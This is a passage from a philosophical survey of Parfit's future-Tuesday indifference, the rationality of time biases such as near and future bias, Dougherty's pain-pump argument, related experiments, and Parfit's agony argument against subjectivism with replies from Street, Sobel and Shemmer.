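| Changeable man on Tuesday | 1 × 100 = 100 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wednesday |
| Constant man on Monday | 0 × 100 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Tuesday |
| Constant man on Tuesday | 0 × 100 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Tuesday |

If the clinic makes its two offers to the constant man, he pays £10 on Monday to have the operation on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he turns down the offer to move it back, and would do so even if it were free. He suffers 100 units of pain and is £10 poorer, but by his own reckoning he has done well, because the badness of his week has fallen from 1 to 0.1.

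No other series of offers would succeed either. He accepts an exchange only if his formula does not rate the new plan, fees included, as worse, and the formula ranks plans the same way whatever day he applies it. To money-pump him, the clinic would have to return him to his original booking with less money. His formula rates that outcome as worse than the plan he started with, so he cannot reach it through exchanges he would accept.

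He is just as consistent about risk. If he has to choose between certain agony on Tuesday and a 1 per cent chance of a 1-unit pain on Wednesday, he compares 0 with 0.01 and takes the agony. Since he always chooses the option with the lowest expected badness, he satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He also takes later effects into account. The weights apply to the day on which he feels a pain, so if the Tuesday operation would leave him with 2 units of soreness on Wednesday, he would have the Wednesday operation instead.

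The constant man is therefore the ideally coherent eccentric, and the changeable man can become like him by sticking to the preferences he has on Monday. Anyone who thinks the constant man irrational has to object to his giving no weight to pain on Tuesdays.

### Street's Indy

It is hard to object to the constant man giving future Tuesdays zero weight without knowing what his Tuesdays are like. Parfit's description does not help, because his man cares normally about Tuesday's pain once it arrives. According to Chappell, Street argues that the constant man looks much less irrational once we imagine him in detail.

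Her example is Indy, who goes through regular psychological cycles, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history. In one part of each cycle, which happens to fall on Tuesday, he feels detached from any pain. For instance, a predator may have come into his ancestors' valley every seventh day, and those untroubled by the pain of their wounds could fight on and left more children. Since Tuesday's pains do not trouble Indy while they last, he does not dread them beforehand or regret them afterwards.

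Indy can still feel pain on Tuesdays, but he does not care that he is in pain. Chappell calls this "meta-hedonic" indifference. If Indy stays calm, we may think that he does not really suffer. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who detaches himself from the searing pain of hot coals. Indy is strange, but his choices make good sense. He sees the dentist on Tuesdays, as the rest of us would if the dentist had anaesthetic only on that day.

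Street seems to have wanted the example to support a general claim about value. The subtitle of her paper, as Philosophie.ch lists it, ends with *the Contingency of What Matters*. The argument might be that if evolution had made us like Indy, Tuesday's pain would not matter to us, and we would not be mistaken.

But Parfit can accept everything in this description. He already held that liking or disliking a sensation cannot be irrational, and Indy has a dislike that comes and goes. If we measure suffering instead of the strength of the sensation, an operation that would cause Indy 100 units of suffering on a Wednesday causes him almost none on a Tuesday. His preferences then need not refer to the day, because he can count suffering equally on every day, as an ordinary hedonist does, and still book the operation for Tuesday.

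### Chappell's experience machine

Chappell makes this objection by imagining Indy locked in a dungeon without a clock or a window. One day Indy may notice that he no longer cares about his pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. His indifference comes before any belief about the date, whereas the man Parfit wanted us to imagine is indifferent because of the date. Indy's preferences may therefore depend on how the pain feels, and it may be a coincidence that the pain falls on a Tuesday.

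To remove the coincidence, Chappell proposes a third version of the case, in which the man's psychology is the same every day and his preferences refer to Tuesday as such. If this man, the calendar man, wrongly believes that today is not Tuesday, his pain feels as agonizing as on any other day. He could not use his feelings to work out the date in the dungeon. If he lost count of the days, he would suffer through Tuesday like everyone else, and if his jailer later told him which day it had been, he would conclude that the suffering had not mattered.

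Chappell then offers a choice that separates caring about suffering from caring about the calendar. It uses an experience machine, a device that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974, which can give a person any experience from the inside. There are two options:

1. On Tuesday, the machine gives him the complete experience of intense suffering. If necessary it convinces him that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the pain.
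2. On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

The calendar man chooses Tuesday, because his formula multiplies the intense suffering by 0. It is less clear what Indy would do, and Chappell argues that either choice is a problem for Street. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sensible, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. He was only able to avoid suffering then, and the machine has removed that ability. If he chooses Tuesday, he really is indifferent, but he no longer seems reasonable, because he has lost the calm that made his attitude intelligible.

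### How Street could reply

Street could let Indy choose Wednesday and argue that her defence never needed him to be indifferent to real suffering. On this reply, people who call the Tuesday man irrational are usually picturing the changeable man, who screams on the operating table and curses the choice he made the day before. His attitudes conflict, and a subjectivist can say so. Indy is merely odd, because his attitudes do not conflict.

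She can also ask what the calendar man is like on a Tuesday when he knows the date. If he is in agony and wants above all for it to stop, his preferences have changed since Monday, and he is the changeable man. If he does not mind, he is detached, as Indy is, and it is doubtful that he is suffering. Chappell's machine combines agony with indifference only by deceiving him about the date. He wants the pain to stop because he wrongly thinks it is Wednesday, and subjectivists who idealize can discount that desire as they discount the petrol drinker's.

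This is her best reply, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that someone can hate a pain without wanting it, all things considered, to stop. A penitent may hate every stroke of the whip and still, on reflection, not want the whipping to end. The calendar man might likewise hate his agony on a Tuesday, know what day it is, and decline to pay a penny to stop it. He has no purpose like the penitent's, but that doesn't mean his attitudes conflict. Street could answer that the hatred is itself a desire for the pain to end, and that the man contradicts himself by giving it no weight. But people often give a desire no weight in deciding what to do, and that need not make them incoherent.

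The other weakness concerns the deception. The man in the machine is wrong about the date but not about how much he is suffering. He also chooses Tuesday before the machine starts, knowing that it will deceive him and that the agony will be as bad as any other, so his preference passes the test of full information. The theory's verdict on him once he is inside the machine is worse. Railton's fully informed version of him has the same final desires and knows that it is Tuesday, so this version wants nothing done. The theory therefore disregards the tortured man's wish for the torture to stop, under the same rule that sensibly disregarded the petrol drinker's mistake.

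Street could accept that verdict too and call the calendar man, like Indy, strange but not irrational. Chappell claims only that genuine future-Tuesday indifference still seems intuitively as irrational as ever. He does not identify a contradiction in it, and the weighted sum suggests that there is none. But Street would then need a new explanation of why the calendar man seems irrational. She could not say that people fail to imagine his Tuesdays, because Chappell specifies that they feel like anyone else's bad days.

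Parfit's explanation, that the man draws an arbitrary line, also doesn't seem quite right. Someone who will wear his green tie only on Tuesdays draws an equally arbitrary line, and nobody thinks he has made a serious mistake. If he insisted on walking barefoot through the snow every Tuesday, people would worry about him, and they would worry more the more it hurt. The line is just as arbitrary in both cases, so most of the force of Parfit's example must come from the agony. Parfit later put agony at the centre of his case against subjectivism.

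## Does rationality require equal concern for every part of one's life?

The calendar man gives no weight to agony on Tuesdays, and nobody has found a contradiction in his preferences. A philosopher who still thinks him irrational may appeal to a general rule about time, most obviously temporal neutrality, which requires a person to give equal weight to equal goods and harms at every time in her life. But almost everybody breaks this rule, and most people see nothing wrong with how they break it.

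Podgorski (2024), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, describes waiting for a favourite director's first film in a decade. He buys opening-night tickets, though he could have had better seats a week later. This is *near bias*, caring less about pleasures and pains the further off they are. As he leaves the cinema, he envies friends who have not yet seen the film. This is *future bias*, wanting one's pleasures to lie ahead and one's pains behind. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, gives an example of future bias about pain. Alfred's date has taken him to hear an experimental violin ensemble, and he knows the piece lasts exactly 54 minutes. He would like a shorter piece, but he also wants those same 54 minutes to be over.

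Neutrality forbids only caring about the timing of a pleasure or pain for its own sake. A neutral person can still choose a dinner tonight over a voucher for next year, because the restaurant may have closed by then. She can also care about the order of events in her life. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, notes that a neutralist may think it better to begin in disgrace and gain honour later than the other way round.

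### The patient who hopes it is over

Parfit's best-known case against neutrality concerns a hospital patient whose operation is safe but agonizing. He has to stay awake for it, and afterwards a drug makes him forget it. He wakes up not knowing whether he has had it yet, and his nurse cannot remember which of two patients he is. In Parfit's version, quoted in Phillips's *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* (2021), either he suffered for ten hours yesterday or he will suffer for one hour later today. In Dougherty's version, he either suffered for four hours yesterday or will suffer for one hour tomorrow.

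Most people who imagine being this patient hope that the operation was yesterday, even though their lives would then contain three more hours of agony, or nine more in Parfit's version. A patient who was neutral between past and future would hope for the single hour tomorrow. Many philosophers have thought the usual preference too obviously rational to need a defence, and some think a patient without it would be making a mistake.

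In *Temporal Neutrality* (2007), Chappell defends neutrality by separating feelings from preferences. It makes sense for an audience to grow excited as the theatre lights go down, and nobody regrets the excitement afterwards, but people do regret choosing a small pleasure over a greater one because it was closer. On this view, the patient's relief is a feeling like the excitement. Chappell thinks that if the patient could choose between the operations, by time travel or prayer, it would be irrational to choose the longer one. In *Preferring Pains to be Past* (2007), Chappell adds that if no choice is possible, it is hard to see what the patient's preference amounts to beyond relief.

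Dougherty answers that people have plenty of preferences they cannot act on. Nearly everyone, for example, would prefer that the First World War had not happened. The patient seems to have such a preference too. He is relieved to learn which of two histories is his, and his relief would be hard to understand if he did not rank one above the other.

### The argument from arbitrariness

The simplest explanation of what is wrong with the Tuesday man uses a principle about reasons:

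1. A rational person's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give her no reason to prefer one thing to another.
2. The day of the week on which a pain falls is an arbitrary difference.
3. The Tuesday man's preferences depend on it.
4. So he is irrational.

Podgorski adapts the argument from Meghan Sullivan and applies it to a cleaner case than Parfit's. Garfield hates pain on Mondays. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than the same operation with anaesthetic next Monday, and he is relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. His aversion covers past Mondays as well as future ones, so he has no further peculiarity about past and future. The man who never minds Tuesdays is similar, since he too weighs a pain by its day rather than its distance from the present.

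Ordinary tastes do not refute premise 1, because liking a taste is a reason to choose it. But a critic might replace premise 2 with the claim that it makes no difference in itself whether a pain comes next week or next year. Henry Sidgwick and Rawls both argued this way against near bias, as *Bias Towards the Future* reports, and the same reasoning seems to apply to yesterday and tomorrow. If timing never matters in itself, the relieved patient is irrational too, along with nearly everyone. Anyone who wants to condemn only the Tuesday man therefore has to accept that timing sometimes matters, and explain why a pain's being over is a reason to mind it less but its falling on a Tuesday is not.

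The traditional position is that near bias is irrational but future bias is permissible or even obligatory. Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021) call this the hybrid view in *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Event*. Neutralists reply that nobody can consistently reject near bias and accept future bias.

But the word "arbitrary" makes the dilemma seem stronger than it is. An arbitrary difference is one that gives no reason, so premise 2 needs a separate defence for each difference. Most parents care more about a child's pain because the child is theirs, but not because the child was born on a certain weekday. They can treat the first fact as a reason without treating the second as one. Likewise, someone can hold without contradiction that it matters whether a pain is past but not whether it falls on a Tuesday, though she owes an explanation.

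Many philosophers would reject premise 1. Hume's followers think there are no reasons for final desires, so nobody can be at fault for having a final desire without a reason. Podgorski also mentions Lowry and Peterson's view that some grounds for a desire give no reason for or against it, and that a desire based on them is permissible. A subjectivist can defend both Garfield and the Tuesday man by saying that the day gives each of them a reason because he cares about it. Sullivan calls premise 1 an "elementary requirement of consistency and coherence", but Podgorski objects that someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason has no other attitude that conflicts with the preference. The argument therefore implies that the Tuesday man is substantively irrational, and it can persuade only people who believe in substantive irrationality.

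Adding that a rational person looks after her own interests does little to show that Garfield is irrational. He can care about his life as a whole and also, separately, about Mondays, just as a painter can care about her own good and also about making something beautiful. Anyone who criticizes Garfield but not the painter has to argue that Mondays are not worth caring about, which brings back the argument from arbitrariness.

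### A line between Tuesday and yesterday

Near bias has a defence that Tuesday indifference lacks. Parfit and Jeff McMahan, among others, thought that a person's special concern for her future depends on psychological connections such as memories, intentions and shared values, which tend to weaken with time. McMahan imagines a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more good years but would erase her memories and change her character completely. He expects most people to doubt that she should take it, and his explanation is that she has less reason to care about someone so loosely connected to her.

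Podgorski suspects that most people would take the treatment if they were sure of surviving it. He also points out that we can be less closely connected to ourselves in the near future than in the more distant future. A student who is about to go through a year of extreme socialism, and then return to her present opinions, would have to care less about next year than about the year after. We also do not think that a stranger's suffering matters less because he disagrees with us. Even if the defence worked, it would not justify the preference of Parfit's patient, who is connected to himself yesterday about as closely as to himself tomorrow.

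Hare (2013), in *Time*, surveys attempts to find a difference between past and future pains that would justify the patient's preference. On one theory of time, future events exist and past ones no longer do, so perhaps it makes sense to care more about future pains. But past pains did exist, and Hare knows of no reason to believe the theory that would persuade someone without future bias. Another suggestion is that the past is settled and the future still open. That might explain why we attend more to the future, but not why anyone would want a pain to be in the settled past. Others point out that we cannot change the past. Phillips, following Parfit, replies that a prisoner certain to be tortured this afternoon, and unable to do anything about it, would still mind more than if the torture were over.

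Hare adds that these theories would justify too much. If past events mattered less because they no longer existed, this would be true of every bad event, but Hare does not feel that way about all of them. He wants his own dental surgery or an awkward meeting with a colleague to be over. But if he knew that his wife would be unfaithful once this week, he would not care whether it had happened yet. If his daughter were asleep in front of him, he would prefer her to have had the worse operation yesterday rather than have the milder one today. If she were on a distant retreat and out of contact for two months, he would want her to have the milder one.

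A defender might say that a pain is bad only because of how it feels, and nobody feels it once it has stopped, while a betrayal remains a betrayal. But nobody feels tomorrow's pain yet either, and this explanation does not account for the daughter's case. Some people tell Hare that past pains matter less simply because they are past, and that justifications have to stop somewhere. But Garfield could defend his attitude to Mondays in the same way. Hare allows that these people may be right but wants to look for an argument first.

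### Dougherty's pain pump

Dougherty argued against future bias without assuming that timing never matters. A future-biased person's preferences change as time passes. On Monday, she would rather have a two-hour operation on Thursday than a four-hour one on Tuesday. When she wakes on Wednesday, unable to remember Tuesday, she hopes she has already had the longer one. Although she cannot change the past, Dougherty found that she can still act on this preference by insuring herself.

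The argument also requires that she be averse to risk, meaning that in any fifty-fifty gamble she will pay at least a small amount to bring the two outcomes closer together. She might, for instance, trade a lottery ticket that pays $20 or nothing for one that pays $10.90 or $8.90, though its expected value is ten cents lower.

On Monday she learns that she is on one of two courses of surgery, with equal probability. The early course is four hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course is three hours on Thursday. Every operation is equally painful, and she forgets each one for several days. The hospital then offers her two pills:

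- On Monday, a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one.
- On Wednesday, a pill that lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes if she is on the early course and shortens it by 30 minutes if she is on the late one.

| What she is weighing | Early course | Late course | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, without a pill | 5 h | 3 h | 2 h |
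| Monday, with the first pill | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 1 h |
| Wednesday, pain still to come | 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 3 h |
| Wednesday, with the second pill | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min | 2 h |

On Monday she takes the first pill, which adds one minute to her expected pain but halves the gap between the two courses. On Wednesday she ignores Tuesday's pain, so the late course is now the worse one, and she takes the second pill because it narrows the gap without adding to her expected pain. Her total is then 5 hours and 1 minute on the early course or 3 hours and 1 minute on the late one. Either way, she has an extra minute of pain on Thursday and no benefit from it.

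Foreseeing this outcome does not prevent it. Dougherty shows that on each day she prefers to take the pill she is offered, whether or not she takes the other. Her Monday self and her Wednesday self are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what she prefers and both like the result less than if neither had taken a pill. A neutral patient avoids this because on Wednesday she still counts the four hours on Tuesday. If she has taken the first pill, she compares 4 hours 31 minutes with 3 hours 31 minutes. The second pill would widen that gap, so she refuses it.

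These figures work only on someone who discounts past pain fairly heavily. If she considered an hour of past pain as bad as 45 minutes of future pain, the two options would seem equally bad to her on Wednesday, and she too would refuse the second pill. But other figures would work on someone with a weaker bias.

Dougherty considers four responses and finds none decisive. We could say that a rational person can be a pain pump if she has no way to bind herself in advance, but then Francene could excuse her circular preferences in the same way. We could blame risk aversion, but then it might be irrational to buy fire insurance from a company that expects to profit. We could say that each attitude is permissible and only the combination is irrational, but Dougherty thinks this looks ad hoc. He somewhat hesitantly chooses the fourth response, which is to give up future bias.

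*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* defends the option of blaming the combination of future bias and risk aversion, rather than future bias itself. Circular preferences already show that individually harmless attitudes can be irrational together. Dougherty needs the principle that this happens only when we can see intuitively why the attitudes clash, and the paper finds little reason to believe it. Someone who is future-biased but doesn't mind risk loses nothing by her bias, so it is hard to see what a critic could hold against her. This seems to be the best reply available to a defender of future bias.

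The pump does not work against the constant Tuesday man, because he ranks plans the same way every day. Podgorski notes that many arguments against other time biases do not apply to someone like Garfield. A philosopher who relied only on pumps would have to count the relieved patient as suspect and the constant Tuesday man as perfectly rational, which is the reverse of what nearly everyone thinks.

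Some forms of near bias are also consistent over time. Suppose a woman halves the weight of a pain for each year that separates her from it. She prefers 3 units of pain in five years to 1 unit in three years, since 3/32 is less than 1/8. Two years later the pains are three years and one year away, and she still prefers the larger one, since 3/8 is less than 1/2. Her preference stays the same until the smaller pain arrives.

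### Regret and changing rates of exchange

Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue in *Against Time Bias* (2015) that anyone who rejects near bias should accept complete neutrality. Their argument combines future bias with a wish to avoid regret. Regretting a choice here means preferring that one had chosen otherwise. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* illustrates the argument with two dogs, Annie and Freddie, who must take turns with a kangaroo bone. If Freddie goes first, he will regret it as soon as he finishes, because his pleasure will be past and Annie's still to come. He will never regret going second, so he wants to go second and may even accept a slightly smaller bone to do so.

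The smaller bone is meant to show that Freddie loses something because of his bias, but it also weakens the example. Once the chewing is over, both options lie in the past. If Freddie gives past pleasures any weight, he will wish he had had the bigger bone, so he will regret the choice he made to avoid regret. The argument works best against someone who gives the past no weight. A defender of future bias can also question whether this kind of regret is worth avoiding. Freddie knows in advance that he will prefer something else later, and that the change will not come from discovering a mistake.

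Dougherty's later paper is about choices between pleasures or pains and other goods. In his example, Victoria counts five hours of past pain or pleasure as equal to one hour in the future. On Friday she can spend an hour sunbathing, worth 10 to her, or an hour mowing, worth −10, which would give her a tidy lawn worth 15. Mowing therefore totals 5, so she sunbathes. Once the hour is over, the pleasure counts for only 2 and the pain she avoided for only −2, but the lawn would still be worth 15. Mowing now totals 13, so she regrets her choice, though she has learned nothing new.

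Victoria's bias can also affect what she does. On Saturday she decides that her fair share of clearing rubbish from a riverbank is five unpleasant hours. By Sunday she has done them, but with her bias, five past hours now count for only one hour. By that measure she has done only a fifth of her share and should do more.

Dougherty admits that some readers see nothing irrational in Victoria's changes of mind. The riverbank case is more persuasive, because no sensible person would go back to work for that reason. But it may show only that Victoria misunderstands what a fair share is. If her fair share depends on how much she has given up, rather than on how much she now minds having given it up, she can be glad the five hours are over and go home.

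### Whether such preferences can be assessed at all

Phillips thinks both sides make the same mistake. She holds that a person's preference can be rational or irrational only if she could, in principle, reflect on the alternatives and work out from that how much each is worth to her. Someone who prefers sitting on a round square to standing on a round triangle does not have an irrational preference, because she cannot picture either. For pleasures and pains, Phillips adds that the person must be able to represent each experience from the inside, including whatever makes her prefer one to the other. She concludes that nobody has a future-biased preference that meets these conditions.

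It seems hard to see how a pain could appear as past from the inside. Anyone who vividly imagines undergoing surgery imagines it as happening now, so yesterday's operation and tomorrow's would feel the same. If Phillips is right, the patient's hope is neither rational nor irrational, so philosophers can keep calling near bias irrational without explaining why future bias is different.

But her conditions may be too strict. The patient can imagine from the inside what ten hours of surgery would be like, and he also knows that those hours, if they are his, are over. It is not obvious why the fact that they are over has to be part of what he imagines. People easily take into account many relevant facts about an experience that are not part of how it feels, such as the fact that it was a friend's practical joke.

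### What people actually prefer

Parfit relied on his readers to share his reaction to the hospital case, and researchers have since tested whether people do. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main experiments. In one, participants read about an astronaut who eats bland meals on a long voyage, except for a single serving of the dish he most dislikes. Most wanted that meal to have been yesterday rather than tomorrow. In a follow-up with similar stories, most still preferred ten unpleasant past events to one in the future.

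Ruth Lee and her colleagues got a different result in 2020. They asked adults which of two characters they would rather be, one who had just had a painful injection or one who was about to have it. People preferred the pain to be past when the amounts were equal, but typically gave up this preference as soon as the past pain was greater than the future pain.

Unlike Parfit's patient, Lee's characters could remember their pain. In 2022 her team therefore asked people to choose between ten painful events in the past and one in the future, with and without amnesia. Most adults hoped for the ten past events when the memories had gone for good, but showed no clear preference when the memories would soon return. The lack of preference does not count against strong future bias, because bad memories are themselves unpleasant future experiences. A person who cared nothing about past pain might still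 choose one more injection over remembering ten.

Shardlow and colleagues ran two experiments that compared a pain with the memory of it. People gave the memory more importance, relative to the pain, when the pain was past than when it was in the future. They also differed a great deal in their preferences, their reasons for them, and their willingness to trade them off.

*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* reports a test of Dougherty's scenario on 100 philosophy undergraduates, of whom 75 answered all the comprehension questions correctly. Looking ahead, 92 per cent of these 75 preferred the late course. The first pill was taken by 49.3 per cent and the second by 45.3 per cent. The 25.3 per cent who took both ended up with an extra minute of pain. The researchers found no significant association between the two choices; if they were unrelated, about 22 per cent would be expected to take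 both pills.

The study probably understates how common future bias is. The second pill only narrows a gamble, so a student who completely ignored past pain but didn't mind risk would have had no reason to take it. The sample was also small, and the students were probably more used to such puzzles than most people.

Beliefs about control also seem to matter. Fewer people gave future-biased answers when Latham and colleagues asked them to imagine that they could change the past, though Phillips notes that the bias did not disappear.

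These findings don't directly show whether future bias is rational, since most people could be wrong. Podgorski suggests that they might matter indirectly. If we presume that a very common attitude is reasonable until someone shows otherwise, it matters how common the attitude is. An explanation of an intuition can also make us trust it less. If part of the patient's relief comes from a general habit of ignoring what we cannot affect, the relief is weaker evidence that past pain matters less. David Brink similarly suggests that we may prefer our pain to be in the past only because waiting for pain is itself unpleasant. He says that his own intuition fades when he sets the waiting aside.

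*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* gives the data a larger role by suggesting that a preference is irrational if it tends to leave people worse off. By that standard, future bias might be irrational, because 19 of the 34 students who took the second pill had also taken the first. But the standard makes a person's rationality depend on their circumstances, such as whether anyone offers them the pills. A constant Tuesday man would be perfectly rational if he lived where nothing painful ever happened on a Tuesday, but he would become irrational if his dentist started working on Tuesdays.

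### Condemning Tuesday indifference without neutrality

Someone can condemn the Tuesday man without accepting neutrality, because a much weaker rule is enough. The rule might require only that people give some weight to any agony they will suffer later. The Tuesday man breaks it because he gives Tuesday's agony no weight. The woman who halves the weight of a pain for each year of delay obeys it, because repeated halving never reaches zero. So does Parfit's patient, who cares about tomorrow's hour of pain but wishes it were already over.

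The weaker rule permits some attitudes that seem almost as strange as the Tuesday man's, such as counting pains on Tuesdays at a tenth of their size. To criticize these as well, we would have to add that the day of the week is no reason to discount a pain, while leaving open whether its distance or its being past is one. This position is consistent, but nobody has yet given a good explanation of why being past should count when being on a Tuesday does not, so anyone who holds it is relying on her conviction about each case. The neutralist has a single explanation for all the cases, but has to tell the relieved patient that he is hoping for the wrong thing.

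A subjectivist cannot use even the weaker rule as it stands. The constant man is irrational under that rule even though his attitudes do not conflict, so the rule presupposes that agony gives a person a reason whether or not he cares about it.

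## Parfit's agony argument

The claim that agony gives people a reason to avoid it, whether or not they care, is the first premise of Parfit's argument against subjectivism in *On What Matters* (2011). He had other arguments against the view, but Sobel points out that this is the only one he called decisive. It runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony.
2. Subjectivism implies that a person has no such reason if, even after ideal deliberation, she has no present desire that avoiding the agony would serve.
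3. There could be such a person.
4. So subjectivism is false.

Ideal deliberation here means thinking the matter through with all the relevant facts, vividly imagined, and without errors of reasoning.

Suppose that Joan will have a day of agony next year unless she presses a button today. Pressing it has no downside, and the button stops working tonight. She knows all this and has pictured the day as clearly as anyone can. But she has no present wish that pressing the button would serve, such as a wish to spare her husband the sight of her suffering, to keep the day free for work, or to please whoever gave her the button. When the day comes, she will scream and beg for the pain to stop. Premise 1 implies that she has a reason to press the button today, but subjectivism, as Parfit understood it, implies that she has none.

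A subjectivist may suspect that Joan hasn't really taken in what the day will be like. Sidgwick described a future pain that leaves a person unmoved as "foreseen but not fore felt". Sobel thinks that most actual people would stop being indifferent if they had an accurate impression of the pain. But Sidgwick believed, and Sobel grants, that some possible people would stay indifferent even then, so the subjectivist cannot rely on accurate impressions alone.

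### How Joan differs from the Tuesday man

In his 1995 interview, Parfit called the Tuesday man's attitude "quite irrational", but he makes no such claim about Joan in the agony argument. Parfit (2001) distinguished what we have most reason to want and do from what it is most rational for us to want and do. Facts provide reasons, whereas the rationality of a desire or an act depends on what the person believes. If someone had told Joan that the button only worked the lights, she would still have a reason to press it, but she wouldn't be irrational to leave it alone.

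The difference matters because subjectivists often defend eccentrics by pointing out that their attitudes are consistent. Joan may be as consistent as anyone, and an instrumentalist may be right that nothing about her should be called irrational, but neither point settles whether premise 1 is true.

Joan also avoids some of the complications of the Tuesday case. She makes no arbitrary distinction between days, because she may be indifferent to agony on every future day. Street's most effective reply to Parfit was to describe a man who is not troubled by agony on Tuesdays when they come. Street cannot describe Joan this way, because Joan's agony will be as bad as anyone else's.

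### Accepting that Joan has no reason

Most subjectivists have held what Shemmer calls currentism, the view that only a person's current desires give her reasons, apart from reasons to take the means to what she already wants. He counts Williams and Street among its defenders. A currentist can accept Parfit's second premise but reject his first, and say that Joan has no reason to press the button.

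Street does this, according to Shemmer, and tries to explain why it sounds so wrong. Nearly everyone has some present desire that pressing the button would serve, perhaps a general one, such as a wish for one's future to be pleasant or compassion for the person one will become. These people do have a reason to press the button, and they generalize from their own case to conclude that nobody could lack one. Street thinks this conviction would fade if we managed to imagine a consistent person with no such desire.

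The explanation covers most of the people we meet, but it has an odd implication for Joan. Next year, in the middle of her agony, she will bitterly wish that she had pressed the button. If she says that she had a reason to press it and ignored it, a currentist has to say she is mistaken. On the currentist's view, she has a reason during the agony to want it to stop, and she may regret what she did, but she had no reason to prevent the agony on the day when she could have.

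Shemmer has a more general objection that does not depend on such an extreme case. People often think they should look after their future health even when their present desires to neglect it are much stronger than any present desire to protect it. They regard giving in as weakness of will. If reasons come only from present desires, in proportion to their strength, it is hard to see why giving in would be weak.

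Currentists can reply that only the desires a person identifies with give her reasons, so a craving she disowns does not count. They can also recommend that she adopt a policy, such as never having a third glass of wine, while her long-term desires are stronger, and then follow it without reconsidering. But Shemmer notes that such a policy depends on her being short of time or attention when temptation comes. If the conversation at the table turns to drinking policies and she has all evening to consider hers, she has to judge it by what she wants at that moment.

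### Wanting the agony to stop

Another reply is that Parfit's case is impossible, because no state is agony unless the person in it badly wants it to stop. Parfit once held a similar view of pain. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, he wrote that pleasures share no distinctive quality, and that what pains have in common is being unwanted by the people having them at the time. Ventham (2018) uses an account of this kind against his later arguments in *Subjective Normativity*. On her view, an experience is unpleasant because the person having it desires, in a certain way, that it stop.

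This gives subjectivists a good account of present agony. If Joan finds another button next year that will end the pain at once, she will want what it does and so have a reason to press it. But Parfit's case concerns future agony, and he answered that Joan will have the desire only once she is in pain. She can know today that she will want the agony to stop next year without wanting today to prevent it. The definition guarantees the later desire, but by then today's button will no longer work.

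By 2011 Parfit also denied that a desire is what makes a state agony. He distinguished disliking a sensation from wanting not to be in the conscious state of having a sensation one dislikes, which he called a meta-hedonic desire. Joan could fulfil this desire either by losing the sensation or by ceasing to dislike it. Parfit thought that a dislike, unlike a desire, cannot be fulfilled. Joan can also want to avoid a future sensation, but she can dislike only a sensation she is having. Parfit held that nobody has a reason to like or dislike a sensation, but that anyone who dislikes one has a reason to avoid it.

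If dislikes are not desires, a theory that counts only desires may be unable to explain even the reason to escape present agony. Sobel replies that Parfit's contrasts show only that disliking a sensation differs from a meta-hedonic desire, and that the dislike may be another kind of desire, directed at the sensation itself. He also asks how we could tell which of two pains a person dislikes more. The natural way is to ask someone who remembers both which she would rather have, judging only by how they feel, and that looks very much like asking for a preference.

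Sobel thinks it matters little whether dislikes count as desires. Suppose they don't, and that all reasons come from likes, dislikes and desires that people have for no reason. Parfit might not call this view subjectivism, because he seems to have used the name for theories that tie reasons to what motivates a person. But on this view things still matter to people because they happen to care about them, which is what subjectivists have usually wanted to defend.

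### The Reasons Transfer Principle

Sobel agrees with Parfit that Joan has a reason to press the button, so he must explain how the reason she will have next year bears on what she does today. Smith had tried to explain this by arguing that a person who ignores some of her future agony draws an arbitrary distinction, which makes her desires less unified. Parfit replied that a distinction is arbitrary only when the facts give no reason to draw it. To call someone's preference arbitrary, Smith must therefore say which facts about an ordeal give reasons to care about it, but subjectivists deny that such facts give reasons by themselves.

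Sobel thinks subjectivists need something more modest, which he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle. It holds that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about that she gets it. For Joan, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Next year she will desperately want the agony to stop. She will know exactly what it is like, so no idealizing theorist can dismiss the desire as misinformed.
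2. She will therefore have a reason next year to be free of the agony.
3. By the principle, she has a reason today to help bring that about.
4. Pressing the button would do so, and therefore she has a reason to press it.

Sobel makes the principle part of ideal deliberation. On that account, Joan, as Parfit would describe her, has not deliberated ideally, and premise 3 of Parfit's argument is false.

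Parfit thought that subjectivists could not impose such a requirement on people who do not already care about their futures. Sobel answers that every subjectivist imposes a similar requirement. According to idealizing theories, a person's reasons depend on what she would want if she were better informed, even if she has no interest in that. Likewise, a person with a reason to achieve an end has a reason to take the means, whether or not she approves of that rule. The transfer principle doesn't require Joan to care about any particular thing, since it would give her no reason to avoid the sensation if she were never going to mind it.

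Parfit also suggested, in conversation with Sobel, that a procedural requirement can govern the inputs to deliberation but not its outcome. On this view, requiring Joan to end up caring about next year would be too substantive for a subjectivist. But transitivity restricts the preferences a person may end up with, and philosophers have always counted it as a formal requirement.

If Parfit still refused to call the resulting view subjectivism, Sobel would give up the name. All reasons would still ultimately come from concerns that people have no reason to have. This seems a fair reply in Joan's case, since Sobel and Parfit agree that she has a reason to press the button and that nobody has a reason to dislike a sensation in the first place. To refute Sobel's remaining view, a critic would need an example of someone who has a reason to care about something but will never come to care about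 it. Caligula, who will never come to care about his victims' pain, is a better example than Joan.

### Whether her later concerns count today

Shemmer is also a subjectivist, but he thinks Sobel's case for the principle is circular. Sobel says that a person who follows the principle serves her own concerns. But following it doesn't serve Joan's present concerns, and the question was whether her later ones should count today.

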